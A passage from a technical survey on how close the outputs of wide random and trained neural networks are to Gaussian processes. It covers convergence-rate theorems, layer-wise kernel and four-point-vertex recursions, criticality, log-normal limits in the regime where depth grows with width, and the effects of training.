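Basteri and Trevisan (2022), in *Quantitative Gaussian Approximation of Randomly Initialized Deep Neural Networks*, proved that W₂ is at most a constant times 1/√N for any finite set of inputs and any fixed depth. The activation function must be Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, as the ReLU's is. At each layer, the proof replaces the incoming preactivations with Gaussian ones, bounds the resulting error, and adds the error from the layer's finite width.

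Basteri and Trevisan suspected that the true rate was faster. They sampled 100,000 networks at each width, with one to four hidden layers, and computed W₂ between these outputs and 100,000 Gaussian draws. On a logarithmic plot, the fitted slopes were steeper than −1/2. With up to six inputs, the curves flattened at large widths, which they attribute to sampling error. Such experiments generally have this problem, because the measured distance between two finite samples is above zero even when both come from the same distribution. For one output and samples of 100,000, sampling alone gives a W₁ of about 0.006 standard deviations, as much as the real deviation of the ReLU network at a width of 160. Comparing two Gaussian samples beforehand shows how large this error is.

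Trevisan (2023), in *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights*, then proved the faster rate, 1/N, for Wasserstein distances of every order, provided that the limiting kernel, written as a matrix over the chosen inputs, is invertible in every layer. Without this condition, Trevisan's bound is again of order 1/√N.

Favaro and colleagues proved a rate of only 1/√N in the convex distance for several inputs and conjectured that 1/N was possible. Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, proved 1/N in total variation, and hence in the convex distance, again for invertible kernels. They bound the relative entropy, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and then use known inequalities to get bounds on total variation and W₂. The same rate holds for derivatives of the output with respect to the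 input.

The condition on the kernel is usually easy to check. Celli and Peccati cite a theorem for continuous activation functions that are not polynomials. If the network has random biases, it is enough that the inputs are all different. Without biases, it is enough that no input is a multiple of another, but this is not necessary. For a ReLU network without biases, the kernel matrix at the inputs 1 and −1 has 1/2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so it is invertible although −1 is a multiple of 1. At the inputs 1 and 2 the matrix is singular, because the second output is always twice the first. Even then, W₂ falls as 1/N, since the problem reduces to a single output.

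If the kernel is singular, the Gaussian limit lies entirely in a lower-dimensional subspace. The outputs of a finite network may never fall in that subspace, and in that case the convex distance is 1 at every width. Favaro and colleagues avoid this by comparing the network with a Gaussian that has the network's own covariance.

### Other weight distributions

The proofs above use the fact that, with Gaussian weights, the output is exactly Gaussian once we fix the earlier layers. Other weights lack this property. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Ross, 2025) handles them by comparing the network with one whose last-layer weights are Gaussian with the same variance. The resulting bound on W₁ doesn't require an invertible kernel, but it falls very slowly as the width N grows. The rate is N^(−1/6) for one hidden layer and at best N^(−1/36)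 for two, so halving the bound with two hidden layers would take a network about 70 billion times as wide.

Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proves the rate 1/√N for independent, identically distributed weights with mean zero, Gaussian offsets and any Lipschitz activation function. The bound covers the Kolmogorov distance and W₁ for one input, and the convex distance for several inputs under extra conditions on the kernel and the activation function. The theorem for one input requires the weights to have a finite 20th moment with one hidden layer and a finite 40th moment with two. The proof needs these moments, but they don't mark a threshold at which networks change their behaviour. Celli weakens the requirement for bounded activation functions.

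The constants in Celli's bounds are explicit, which allows the depth to grow slowly with the width. But for one hidden layer, the purely numerical factors in the single-input bound multiply to more than 10²⁰, so at practical widths the theorem gives a rate but no useful estimate of the error.

*Normal approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* (2023) bounds the convex distance and W₁ for Gaussian weights and an activation function that is not Lipschitz. When the weights have infinite variance, the limit is a stable distribution. According to Celli, the only known convergence rates for this case are the ones Favaro and colleagues prove in *Deep Stable neural networks*.

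### When the number of inputs grows

The constants in these theorems must depend on the inputs, which we can see by counting weights. A network with 100 hidden units, ten input components and no offsets has 1,100 weights, so its outputs at 1,101 inputs lie on a surface of at most 1,100 dimensions. A Gaussian with an invertible covariance matrix lands on that surface with probability zero, so the total variation distance between it and the network's output distribution is 1. The constant in Celli and Peccati's bound must therefore be at least 100 for those inputs. For n inputs with d components each, the constant must grow at least in proportion to n/(d + 1).

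Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, work out this growth for Basteri and Trevisan's bound with one hidden layer. Under a condition that holds for polynomial activation functions,

W₂ ≤ D√(n/N),

where n is the number of inputs and D depends on neither n nor N. This bound is informative only if the width is larger than the number of inputs. The growth comes from the definition of W₂, which adds up the squared gaps at all inputs. If the gap is the same at each of 100 inputs, the total is ten times the gap at one. Dividing by √n gives the error per input, for which the bound is D/√N.

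Since this bound no longer depends on n, Wiederhold and colleagues can extend it to the whole function by covering a region with an ever finer grid of inputs. They pair each random network with a random function from the Gaussian process and take the largest gap between the two in the region. For any closed and bounded region, the root mean square of that largest gap, called the supremum-norm distance, is at most a constant times 1/√N.

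The proof needs a polynomial activation function because the network's output is then a polynomial of limited degree. For example, with f(z) = z², one input component and no offsets, the output is x² times the output at x = 1, so one number determines the whole function. For degree 2 and ten input components, the kernel matrix has rank at most 66, regardless of the number of inputs. The constant still grows quickly with the number of components because it contains a factor of (r + 1)^d for degree r and d components. Here that factor is 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

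The result does not cover ReLU or hyperbolic tangent networks. Wiederhold and colleagues expect a slower rate for these, one that worsens as the number of input components grows. For smooth activation functions and inputs in a ball, Favaro and colleagues prove a rate of N^(−1/8) at any fixed depth, using a distance that includes the derivatives of the network's output.

The next table collects the main results.

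| Result | Conditions | Distance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favaro and colleagues | Gaussian weights, one input | total variation, W₁ | 1/N, with matching lower bound |
| Basteri and Trevisan | Gaussian weights, Lipschitz activation, any finite set of inputs | W₂ | 1/√N |
| Trevisan | the same, with invertible kernels | W_p for every p | 1/N |
| Celli and Peccati | Gaussian weights, invertible kernels | total variation, W₂ | 1/N |
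| Celli | general weights, Gaussian offsets, Lipschitz activation | Kolmogorov and W₁ for one input, convex for several | 1/√N |
| Wiederhold and colleagues | Gaussian weights, one hidden layer, polynomial activation, all inputs in a bounded region | W₂ in the supremum norm | 1/√N |

### Why some bounds fall as 1/√N and the correction as 1/N

For symmetric weights, the leading Edgeworth term falls as 1/N, but several of these bounds fall only as 1/√N. With Gaussian weights and one input, the slower rate comes from the method of proof.

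The output distribution is the mixture of Gaussians that Nica and Ortmann describe, whose variances A average 1 and differ from 1 by an amount of order 1/√N. The mixture differs from the limit by an amount of order 1/N. Networks with A above 1 and networks with A below 1 change the distribution in opposite directions, so in the mixture these changes cancel to first order and leave a second-order effect proportional to the average of (A − 1)². Comparing each Gaussian with the limit and averaging the distances gives a weaker bound, of order 1/√N, because distances are never negative and so cannot cancel.

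In the ReLU network with one hidden layer, averaging the distances gives a total variation of about 0.43/√N, while the true value is about 0.88/N. The averaged value is about five times too large at width 100 and fifty times too large at width 10,000. Celli and Peccati say they reach 1/N because their proof avoids this kind of conditioning.

For general weights, the error can actually be of order 1/√N. The skewed output weights from the previous section, with values 2 and −1, give a Kolmogorov distance of about 0.11/√N. The ±1 contributions are symmetric, but the gaps between their possible sums also produce an error of order 1/√N. Gaussian offsets, which Celli assumes, smooth out those gaps but do not remove the effect of skewness. A theorem that covers all weight distributions with mean zero and enough moments therefore cannot guarantee an error smaller than order 1/√N, though symmetric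 weights with a smooth density may have one.

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Gaussian weights and one input, the Berry–Esseen bound guarantees a Kolmogorov distance below 0.01 from the Gaussian limit only when the width is at least about 30,000. The Edgeworth term, which is an estimate and not a bound, predicts that a width of about 35 is enough.

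## Repeating the analysis from layer to layer

Merging works for one hidden layer because its units are independent. In a deeper network, the units of each later layer are not independent, because they all receive the same values from the layer before. In *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (2019), Yaida handled this dependence by averaging over one layer at a time and tracking a few quantities from layer to layer. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), based on research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida solved the resulting equations for many activation functions. In both works, adding a layer takes the place of a round of merging.

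### Averaging over one layer

Suppose a network has h hidden layers of n units each. (Both works count the output as a layer too, so their depth L is h + 1.) The preactivation of unit i in layer ℓ + 1 is

zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(zⱼ),

where the zⱼ on the right are the preactivations of layer ℓ. The offsets bᵢ are Gaussian with variance C_b, and the weights wᵢⱼ are Gaussian with variance C_W/n. In the first layer, the components of the input replace the f(zⱼ), and their number replaces n. The output is the preactivation of layer h + 1.

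The averaging takes two steps. We first hold the preactivations of layer ℓ fixed and average over the weights and offsets that follow. As with one hidden layer, this makes the preactivations of layer ℓ + 1 independent Gaussians that all have the same variance,

A = C_b + (C_W/n) Σⱼ f(zⱼ)².

We then average over the preactivations of layer ℓ, which vary from network to network and make A vary too. To leading order, A has mean K, the kernel at a single input, and variance V/n. Yaida calls V the four-point vertex because it comes from averages of products of four preactivations. The output is again a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. Its fourth cumulant is 3V/n and its excess kurtosis is 3V/(nK²). Yaida shows that the higher cumulants are of order 1/n² or smaller, so K and V are enough for the leading correction to the Gaussian.

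The rule for K follows from averaging the formula for A:

K_(ℓ+1) = C_b + C_W E[f(z)²], where z is Gaussian with variance K_ℓ.

For two inputs, f(z)² becomes f(z)f(z′), where z and z′ are jointly Gaussian with the covariances of layer ℓ.

V changes for two reasons. First, a network whose variance in layer ℓ is K + δ instead of K passes part of the difference on. The variance in the next layer changes by χδ on average, where χ is C_W times the derivative of E[f(z)²] with respect to K. Second, A is an average over only n hidden units, so it varies even if the variance in layer ℓ is exactly K. The two effects add:

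V_(ℓ+1) = χ² V_ℓ + C_W² (E[f(z)⁴] − E[f(z)²]²).

If the widths differ, the first term is also multiplied by the width of layer ℓ divided by the width of layer ℓ − 1. The recursion starts from V₁ = 0, because the first-layer preactivations are exactly Gaussian. K₁ is C_b plus C_W times the mean of the squared input components.

With several inputs, V describes how the covariance at one pair of inputs varies together with the covariance at another pair. The weak dependence found earlier between the outputs at 1 and −1 is an example.

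### Fixed points of the kernel

For the ReLU, E[f(z)²] is K/2, because half of the preactivations are negative and contribute nothing. Without offsets, each layer therefore multiplies K by C_W/2. The choice C_W = 1, which was harmless with one hidden layer, halves the variance in every layer and leaves 1/1,024 of it after ten. With C_W = 2, K stays fixed at every depth, just as dividing by √2 kept the variance fixed when merging pairs. Practitioners call this choice Kaiming or He initialization. Small errors in C_W compound with depth. After fifty layers, C_W = 2.2 multiplies the variance by 117, and C_W = 1.8 divides it by 194.

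For other activation functions, the fixed point K* is the solution of K* = C_b + C_W E[f(z)²]. To first order, each layer multiplies a small deviation from K* by χ, so the deviation grows exponentially with depth if χ is above 1 and shrinks exponentially if χ is below 1. Roberts and Yaida call a network critical if the deviation does neither, borrowing the term from the physics of magnets.

Criticality also requires a condition on pairs of inputs. If two nearby inputs have the same length, each layer multiplies the squared difference between their preactivations by C_W E[f′(z)²], where f′ is the slope of the activation function. This factor must equal 1 too. For the ReLU both factors are C_W/2, so C_W = 2 satisfies both conditions. For the activation function z², the conditions conflict. Its kernel obeys K_(ℓ+1) = C_b + 3C_W K_ℓ², and χ is 6C_W K. Setting χ = 1 gives K = 1/(6C_W), which makes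 the factor for pairs 4C_W K = 2/3. Such a network preserves the size of its signals, but each layer removes a third of the squared difference between nearby inputs.

The kind of fixed point a critical network has depends on its activation function. For linear and ReLU networks, every value of K is fixed, as in the line of Gaussian fixed points for merged units. For the hyperbolic tangent, the critical choice is C_W = 1 without offsets, and the only fixed point is K = 0, which K approaches slowly, as 1/(2ℓ). SWISH and GELU, two smooth relatives of the ReLU, have a fixed point above zero. Roberts and Yaida find no critical choice for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1.

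Even a critical ReLU network does not preserve the whole kernel. Let ρ be the correlation between the preactivations at two inputs of equal length. One ReLU layer turns it into

[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]/π.

For the inputs 1 and −1, the correlation between the first-layer preactivations is −1. It becomes 0 after one hidden layer, then 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60. As the depth ℓ grows, the correlation approaches 1 and the squared difference between the two preactivations falls as 1/ℓ². All inputs of the same length therefore end up with nearly the same output, though their difference shrinks much more slowly than in a network that is not critical, where it shrinks exponentially. Linear networks preserve every correlation. Roberts and Yaida remark that an infinitely wide linear network is not really deep, because its output distribution matches that of a network without hidden layers.

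### The fourth-order term in deep networks

For a linear network, f(z) = z and the critical choice is C_W = 1. Then χ = 1, so each layer carries V over unchanged from the previous layer and adds E[z⁴] − E[z²]² = 3K² − K² = 2K² to it.

For the ReLU with C_W = 2, χ is also 1. The fourth moment is 3K²/2 and the squared second moment is K²/4, so their difference is 5K²/4. Multiplying by C_W² = 4 gives 5K² per layer.

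With h hidden layers, V is therefore 2hK² for the linear network and 5hK² for the ReLU network, and the excess kurtosis of the output is

6h/n (linear) and 15h/n (ReLU).

One hidden layer of ReLUs gives 15/n, as before. Ten layers of width 128 give 150/128, or about 1.2, the same as one hidden layer of about 13 units.

The ReLU network also allows an exact calculation, which tests the formula. Multiplying a preactivation by a positive constant multiplies the ReLU's value by the same constant. In a network without offsets, each layer therefore multiplies the variance A by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. The average of A² grows by 1 + 5/n per layer, and the excess kurtosis is exactly

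3[(1 + 5/n)^h − 1].

The table compares the two formulas at width 128. Its last column replaces (1 + 5/n)^h with e^(5h/n), the value it approaches when h and n grow in proportion.

| Hidden layers | Depth over width, h/n | 15h/n | Exact excess kurtosis | 3(e^(5h/n) − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.078 | 1.17 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 5.9 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
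| 128 | 1 | 15 | 402 | 442 |

The first-order formula underestimates the excess kurtosis by 16% at ten layers and by a factor of three at fifty. At 23 layers the exact excess kurtosis passes 4, the value above which the truncated density given earlier becomes negative.

Yaida compared the theory with simulations of networks that had two hidden layers, with widths n and 2n. The input was a single 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, and each distribution came from a million random networks. The predicted curves matched the simulated ones down to an n of about 10 for linear networks and about 30 for ReLU networks. The first-order formula gives excess kurtoses of 0.9 and 0.75 at those widths, so the approximation worked up to about the same deviation from a Gaussian in both cases.

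These networks had layers of unequal width, so the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers replaces h/n. Yaida notes that Hanin and Rolnick had found the same sum earlier and used it to guide the choice of widths. The narrowest layers contribute most to the sum, with one layer of 8 units adding as much as sixteen layers of 128.

The distribution of the weights matters less in a deep network than in a shallow one. With one hidden layer of width n, uniform weights give an excess kurtosis of 3.48/n, compared with 15/n for Gaussian weights. Deeper layers receive nearly Gaussian preactivations whatever the weight distribution, so each adds the usual 15/n, and only the first and last sets of weights make a difference. With h ≥ 2 hidden layers, the total for uniform weights is about (15h − 14.4)/n. For ten layers of width 128, this is 1.06, compared with 1.17 for Gaussian weights.

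### Activation functions and offsets

The growth of V depends on how much of it each layer passes to the next. The next table gives the results of the recursion for five cases, with K near its limiting behaviour. Only the last case has offsets.

| Network | V added per layer | Fraction of the old V passed on, χ² | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, C_W = 1 | 2K² | 1 | 6h/n |
| ReLU, C_W = 2 | 5K² | 1 | 15h/n |
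| Hyperbolic tangent, C_W = 1 | about 2K² | about 1 − 4/ℓ | about 2h/n for large h |
| Step function, any C_W | K² | 0 | 3/n |
| ReLU, C_W = 1 and C_b = 1 | 1.25K² | 1/4 | about 5/n for large h |

In the hyperbolic tangent network, V and K both shrink with depth. Layer ℓ reduces V/K² by a fraction of about 2/ℓ and adds 2, so the ratio eventually grows as 2ℓ/3. Large preactivations saturate the function, which damps part of the variation between networks.

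A unit with the step function returns 1 for a positive preactivation and 0 for a negative one, regardless of its size. Variation in the variance of one layer therefore never reaches the next. Only the last hidden layer contributes to the error, so Celli's error bound for this activation function depends only on that layer's width.

The last row describes a network that is not critical. K settles at 2, and each layer halves any deviation from it. The same damping stops V from growing, so the output stays about equally close to Gaussian as layers are added. Celli proves a similar bound for activation functions that are bounded and Lipschitz. In that bound, each later layer multiplies an earlier layer's contribution, inside a square root, by 6C_W/(πC_b), so with large enough offsets the early layers contribute little. However, such a network soon gives nearly the same output for different inputs.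 Steady growth of the excess kurtosis is thus a feature of critical networks, which are the ones that can be deep and still give distinct outputs for different inputs.

Offsets do not always stop V/K² from growing. If C_W = 2 and C_b is positive, K grows in proportion to ℓ and V in proportion to ℓ³, so V/K² grows as 5ℓ/3, a third as fast as without offsets. Roberts and Yaida find linear growth of V/K² in every critical case they solve here, with a coefficient that depends on the activation function.

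The mean of A also has a correction of order 1/n, which a further recursion describes. This correction is zero for linear and ReLU networks. For the hyperbolic tangent, K becomes about ½(1/ℓ − 1/(3n)), so the correction lowers the variance by about 2.6% at the tenth layer of a network of width 128. Raising C_W from 1 to 1 + 2/(3n), which is 1.0052 at this width, removes the part of the correction that grows with depth relative to K. Roberts and Yaida expect further adjustments at higher orders, and argue that a network about as deep as it is wide would need these adjustments to be more precise than computers can store.

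### Why depth reverses the effect of merging

Merging pairs of hidden units halves the excess kurtosis in every round, while adding a layer raises it. The ReLU formula 15h/n reflects both effects, since doubling n halves it and increasing h raises it. A departure from the Gaussian is therefore relevant or irrelevant only with respect to a particular transformation.

Merging independent units shrinks the fourth cumulant because unusually large contributions from some units partly cancel unusually small ones from others. All the hidden units in a layer share the variance A, so it affects them all in the same direction, and adding more units does not average the effect away. The random number shared by all the output weights in an earlier example had the same effect. In a deep network, each layer contributes a shared factor of this kind, which is close to 1 because it is an average over n units.

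In a ReLU network without offsets, with h hidden layers of width n, the fourth moment of the output divided by its squared variance is 3(1 + 5/n)^h, so each layer multiplies this ratio by 1 + 5/n. At a width of 128 the factor is about 1.04, and the ratio doubles about every 18 layers. By the definition used for block spins, this is a relevant component, with a factor barely above one. To first order in 1/n, the factor is exactly 1, and the ratio grows because every layer adds a constant amount.

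The ratio of depth to width matters because each layer of width n contributes a relative variance of order 1/n, so h layers contribute a total of order h/n. Roberts and Yaida call this ratio the cutoff of their theory. The first-order formulas are accurate when h/n is small. For ReLU networks, it must be well below 1/5, because it appears in the formulas as 5h/n.

Redrawing only the output weights, with the hidden layers fixed, gives a Gaussian distribution of outputs with standard deviation √A. Across draws of the hidden layers, the logarithm of √A has a standard deviation of about √(5h/(4n)) for h hidden layers of width n. At a width of 128, √A therefore varies by about 10% with one hidden layer and about 31% with ten.

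### Limits in which both depth and width grow

The output distribution depends on the order in which width and depth go to infinity. If the width goes to infinity at fixed depth, the output becomes Gaussian. If the depth goes to infinity at fixed width, the excess kurtosis grows without bound. Roberts and Yaida calculate every even moment of a linear network and find an intermediate limit, in which the depth L and width n both grow with the ratio r = L/n fixed. In this limit, the moment of order 2m is e^(m(m−1)r) times its Gaussian value. The formula holds for each fixed m, but at any finite size it fails for sufficiently high moments.

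For ReLU networks, the limiting distribution follows from the random factors in A. The logarithm of A is a sum of h independent terms, one for each layer, so the central limit theorem applies again, now to layers instead of hidden units. The sum becomes Gaussian with variance 5α and mean −5α/2, where α is the limit of the depth divided by the width. A variable whose logarithm is Gaussian is called log-normal, so A is log-normal. The output converges to

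√K Z₁ exp(−μ + √μ Z₂), with μ = 5α/4,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Celli quotes this theorem from work by Hanin. The mean of −5α/2 keeps the average of A at 1, in units of K, but the average becomes a poor guide to a typical network. When depth equals width, the median of A is 0.08, and only about 13% of networks have a value above 1. A few networks with very large outputs keep the variance where it is.

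If α is zero, the exponential factor disappears and the limit is Gaussian. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021) find the same cases by calculating moments in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*. The moments are Gaussian if depth grows more slowly than width, and match those of the normal log-normal mixture if depth and width grow at the same rate. If depth grows faster than width, the even moments above the second diverge.

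Noci and colleagues also derive the exact output distribution at finite width and depth, for Gaussian weights without offsets. For a given set of active hidden units, a ReLU network is a linear network made of those units, and the output density of a linear network is a special function called the Meijer G-function. The exact density is therefore a weighted sum of these functions, with one term for each combination of active-unit counts in the layers. For ten layers of 128 units, the sum has about 10²¹ terms. A separate term gives the probability that all the units in some layer are inactive, which makes the output exactly zero. That probability is negligible at width 128, but it is 48% for ten layers of four units, where the log-normal limit is a poor approximation.

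Using non-Gaussian weights has little effect in linear networks. By a theorem in Celli's survey, if the weight distribution is symmetric, has finite moments of all orders and has no point masses, then the logarithm of the squared length of the output vector is nearly Gaussian. Its variance β is twice the sum of 1/width over the layers, including the output layer, plus a correction for the weights' excess kurtosis. Only the first layer contributes to the correction, so it does not grow with depth. Celli prints the mean of the logarithm as −1/β, but it should be −β/2, because the normalized squared length averages 1.

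Many modern networks are residual networks, or ResNets, which add a layer's input to its output. Li and Nica (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, prove that ReLU ResNets also have a log-normal limit when depth and width grow in proportion. In their simulations, the Gaussian limit described even basic properties of standard ResNets poorly, while the log-normal limit fitted very well. They also found that fewer than half of the ReLUs are active at initialization. *The Neural Covariance SDE* (2022) describes the covariances of several inputs with a stochastic differential equation, which is the limit of a recursion with many small random steps. For layers of unequal width, the sum of 1/width again replaces the ratio of depth to width.

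Much less is known about general activation functions and weights. Celli's 2026 theorem, which Celli believes is the first for this setting, lets the depth grow with the width n at a rate of up to (log₂ n)^(1/3). It uses the same assumptions as Celli's theorem for fixed depth, plus the condition that the moments of the weights do not grow too fast. If the depth stays below ((½ − ε) log₂ n)^(1/3) for some ε between 0 and ½, the Kolmogorov and W₁ distances from the Gaussian are at most of order n^(−ε). A similar result holds for the convex distance at several inputs, provided the average slope of the activation function does not shrink too fast with depth.

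The general theorem allows very little depth. Two hidden layers require a width above 65,536, three require about 2 × 10¹⁶, and ten require more than 10⁶⁰⁰. These large widths come from the method of proof. For critical linear and ReLU networks with Gaussian weights, Celli's bound is of order √(h/n), where h is depth and n is width, so it goes to zero whenever depth grows more slowly than width. The general theorem shows that some growth in depth is compatible with a Gaussian limit, but it does not show how fast depth can grow before the limit fails.

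### Is the layer recursion a renormalization?

Roberts and Yaida argue that the recursion from layer to layer is completely parallel to the renormalization group, and they call it "representation group flow", partly to share the abbreviation RG. In Wilson's method, a physicist averages over the fluctuations of a field one length scale at a time, and the couplings, which are the numbers in the distribution of what remains, change at each step. In a network, the preactivations of all the layers take the place of the field. Averaging over the first layer, then the second and so on leaves the distribution of the output, and K and V change at each step as couplings do. Roberts and Yaida also point out that one can read the recursion as comparing networks of depth L and L + 1, much as a round of merging compares widths N and 2N.

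Yaida's earlier paper makes the more cautious claim that the procedure closely resembles a renormalization-group flow. Yaida hoped that future work would address fixed points away from the Gaussian and the idea that networks discard irrelevant detail.

The parallel holds well in several respects. The weight variance acts as a rescaling, the kernel has fixed points, and linearizing around them separates growing deviations from shrinking ones. V/K² also grows linearly in networks with different activation functions.

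The analogy with renormalization is weakest on coarse-graining. A round of merging replaces N variables with N/2, but a layer of 128 preactivations produces another 128. The layer-to-layer calculation instead averages over the earlier layers, which requires only that each layer depend on the one before it. The same method works for a share price that changes by a random percentage every day. Averaging over the first nine days gives the distribution of the price after ten, which is approximately log-normal, like that of the variance of a ReLU network, but few people would call that calculation renormalization. The layers also have no built-in length scale. Roberts and Yaida identify the input with the fine-grained end and the output with the coarse-grained one, but the recursion would be the same for an input without any fine detail.

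Another calculation in their book comes closer to coarse-graining. They average over all but m of the units in a single layer and write the density of the remaining ones as

exp(−(g/2) Σzᵢ² + (v/8)(Σzᵢ²)²).

The coefficient g depends on the number of units that remain, m. To first order in 1/n, 1/g = K − (m + 2)V/(2nK). For K = 1 and one earlier ReLU layer of width 128, 1/g is 0.94 if one unit remains and 0.77 if ten do, although each unit has variance 1 in both cases. Here the number of variables actually falls, and a coupling changes to keep the variance the same. When v is positive, the density formula is valid only as an expansion to first order in 1/n, because the quartic term would make the total probability infinite if the formula were treated as a complete density.

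The recursion describes the distribution over random weights. An average over many untrained networks cannot show that any one network discards detail from its input, so claims that a trained network does this need separate evidence.

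## Applying the method after training

Everything so far concerns networks with random weights. Antognini ended by asking how training changes the 1/N departure from a Gaussian. If the departure shrinks, a Gaussian process describes a trained network better than an untrained one. If it persists, the slightly perturbed Gaussian remains the right description. If it grows, a Gaussian process is useful only for early training. He guessed that outputs would stay close to a Gaussian, because Gaussian processes had predicted the training of finite networks well, but he did not try to prove it.

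### Why the pairing rule fails

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the network's error. The error depends on the output, which is a sum over all hidden units, so the change to each unit's weights depends on all the other units.

Suppose a network of width N has the output Σsᵢ/√N, and training continues until the output at x = 1 is exactly 1. The output then has zero variance across training runs. The single contributions sᵢ still vary from run to run, with some variance σ². No unit is special, so every pair has the same covariance c, and

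0 = Nσ² + N(N − 1)c, or c = −σ²/(N − 1).

At a width of 128, the correlation between two units is −1/127, or about −0.008, which is hard to notice in any single pair. But if we merge K units and divide by √K, the variance is σ²(N − K)/(N − 1), so about half of σ² is left after six rounds (K = 64) and none after the seventh (K = 128). Each contribution also now has a mean of 1/√128 ≈ 0.088, which seven rounds multiply by √128 ≈ 11.3 to give the output of 1.

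The sum of two dependent contributions has the distribution

p′(s) = ∫ p₂(t, s − t) dt,

where p₂ is their joint distribution. This is no longer a convolution of p with itself, so squaring φ(k) gives the wrong answer. The next round needs the joint distribution of four units, then of eight, and so on. The transformation has to act on the joint distribution of the whole layer, as it does for the spins of a magnet.

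### When the kernel barely moves

In a very wide network, each weight has to move only a little to fit the data. The neural tangent kernel measures how much the small movements that correct the output at an input x′ also change the output at an input x. It is the sum over all weights of the derivative of the output at x times the derivative at x′. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that in the infinite-width limit this kernel stays fixed during training on squared error. The trained output is then a linear function of the initial outputs, so it remains Gaussian, with a new mean and covariance.

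A small example shows what happens at finite width. Take linear hidden units (f(z) = z), Gaussian weights of variance 1, a single training input x = 1 and a target of 0. The tangent kernel at this input is k = (1/N)Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²), which averages 2 at the start. For gradient descent with very small steps on half the squared error, the output y and the kernel obey

dy/dt = −ky and dk/dt = −4y²/N.

At infinite width, k stays at 2 and the standard deviation of the output shrinks as e^(−2t). At finite width, k differs between networks by about 2/√N, so some networks learn faster than others. To first order in 1/N, the excess kurtosis of the output is

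(48t² − 24t + 6e^(−4t))/N.

| Training time t | Standard deviation of the output | N × excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 2.1 |
| 0.32 | 0.53 | −1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 24 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 144 |

The departure shrinks at first because networks with large outputs tend to have large kernels and so learn faster, which shrinks the tails. Later, differences in learning speed dominate and the tails grow. The formula holds while t² is much smaller than N. The fourth cumulant itself goes to zero because the distribution converges to the target. So in this example the answer to Antognini's question depends on the training time and on whether one measures the departure in units of the output or of its current standard deviation.

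*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* proves an error bound for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. At any fixed training time, the W₂ distance between the output at a test input and the corresponding Gaussian process is at most of order √(log N/N). The theorem assumes Gaussian initial weights, a bounded and sufficiently smooth activation function (the sigmoid qualifies, the ReLU does not), a limiting tangent kernel that is invertible on the training inputs, and a width that is large enough for the data. Experiments in the paper suggest that the result also holds for the ReLU.

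The proof first compares the network with its linearization, a model whose output depends linearly on the changes in the weights, and then compares the linearization with the Gaussian process. The error in the second comparison is of order 1/√N, and at the training inputs it stays that small however long training lasts. In the first comparison, the tangent kernel is close to its limit and the linearization is accurate for most initial draws, but for a few draws one of the kernel's eigenvalues can be close to zero. These draws add a term to the squared distance that grows as t⁸ with training time t. They are so rare that the term still vanishes with increasing width if the training time grows no faster than a power of N.

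The accompanying experiment used 10,000 sigmoid networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256, all trained on one data point, and the distance fell roughly as a power of the width. The proved rate is probably not the best possible, since Trevisan's rate for untrained networks is 1/N. The bound is in units of the output, so it does not rule out a growing excess kurtosis like the one in the table. It also gives little information about the shape of the distribution at training inputs, where the spread shrinks to zero.

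### When hidden units learn features

Feature learning means that the hidden units change their responses enough to change the kernel. Networks with the usual 1/√N scaling cannot do this in the infinite-width limit, as Yang and Hu proved in 2021, but networks of practical width can. The 2025 paper that gives the bound suggests that the t⁸ term may mark the point where feature learning sets in, but it leaves open whether the term is sharp.

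Once hidden units learn features, the output distribution may not be Gaussian. Suppose the data allow two equally good solutions, and each training run is equally likely to end up in either, with all of the network's hidden units adapting to the same one. The output at some test input is then m or −m plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, and its excess kurtosis is −2m⁴/(m² + s²)². For m = s this is −0.5 at every width. Merging more units doesn't make the distribution more Gaussian, because the units in a network all depend on which solution that run reached.

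Feature learning does not always have this effect. Peraza Coppola and colleagues analyze ensembles of trained networks mode by mode and find that, with enough data, even networks whose kernel changes somewhat have a fixed point resembling a Gaussian process.

### Heavy tails from training

Training can also produce heavy-tailed weights from Gaussian ones. The mechanism already appears with a single weight w that stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, fits to pure noise. If the input z is Gaussian with variance 1 and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηz² and adds a random amount. The multiplier is usually smaller than 1 in size, but a run of large inputs can make w very large. After many steps, w has a power-law tail whose exponent q satisfies

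E|1 − ηz²|^q = 1.

The tail exponent falls to 4 at η = 0.38, above which the weight has no finite fourth moment and the 1/N correction to the Gaussian does not exist. It falls to 2 at η = 2/3, above which the variance is infinite. Averaging over 32 examples per step raises the threshold for infinite variance to η = 1.88, close to the rate of 2 at which even the average weight stops converging. Heavy tails from this mechanism are therefore most likely with small batches and high learning rates. This calculation is for one weight, and whether the weights of a particular large network behave the same way has to be measured.

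If the trained contributions were independent with a tail exponent q below 2, their sum would approach a stable distribution. Favaro and colleagues assume this independence, which is natural at initialization. After training, the contributions may be dependent because all units have seen the same examples in the same order. In the extreme case, every contribution in a network is Mgᵢ, where the gᵢ are independent Gaussians and M is a heavy-tailed random number drawn once per network. The correct divisor for the sum is then still √N, and the output is M times a Gaussian. Measuring the tail both among the units of a single network and for one unit across many networks can distinguish these cases, because shared factors show up only in the second measurement.

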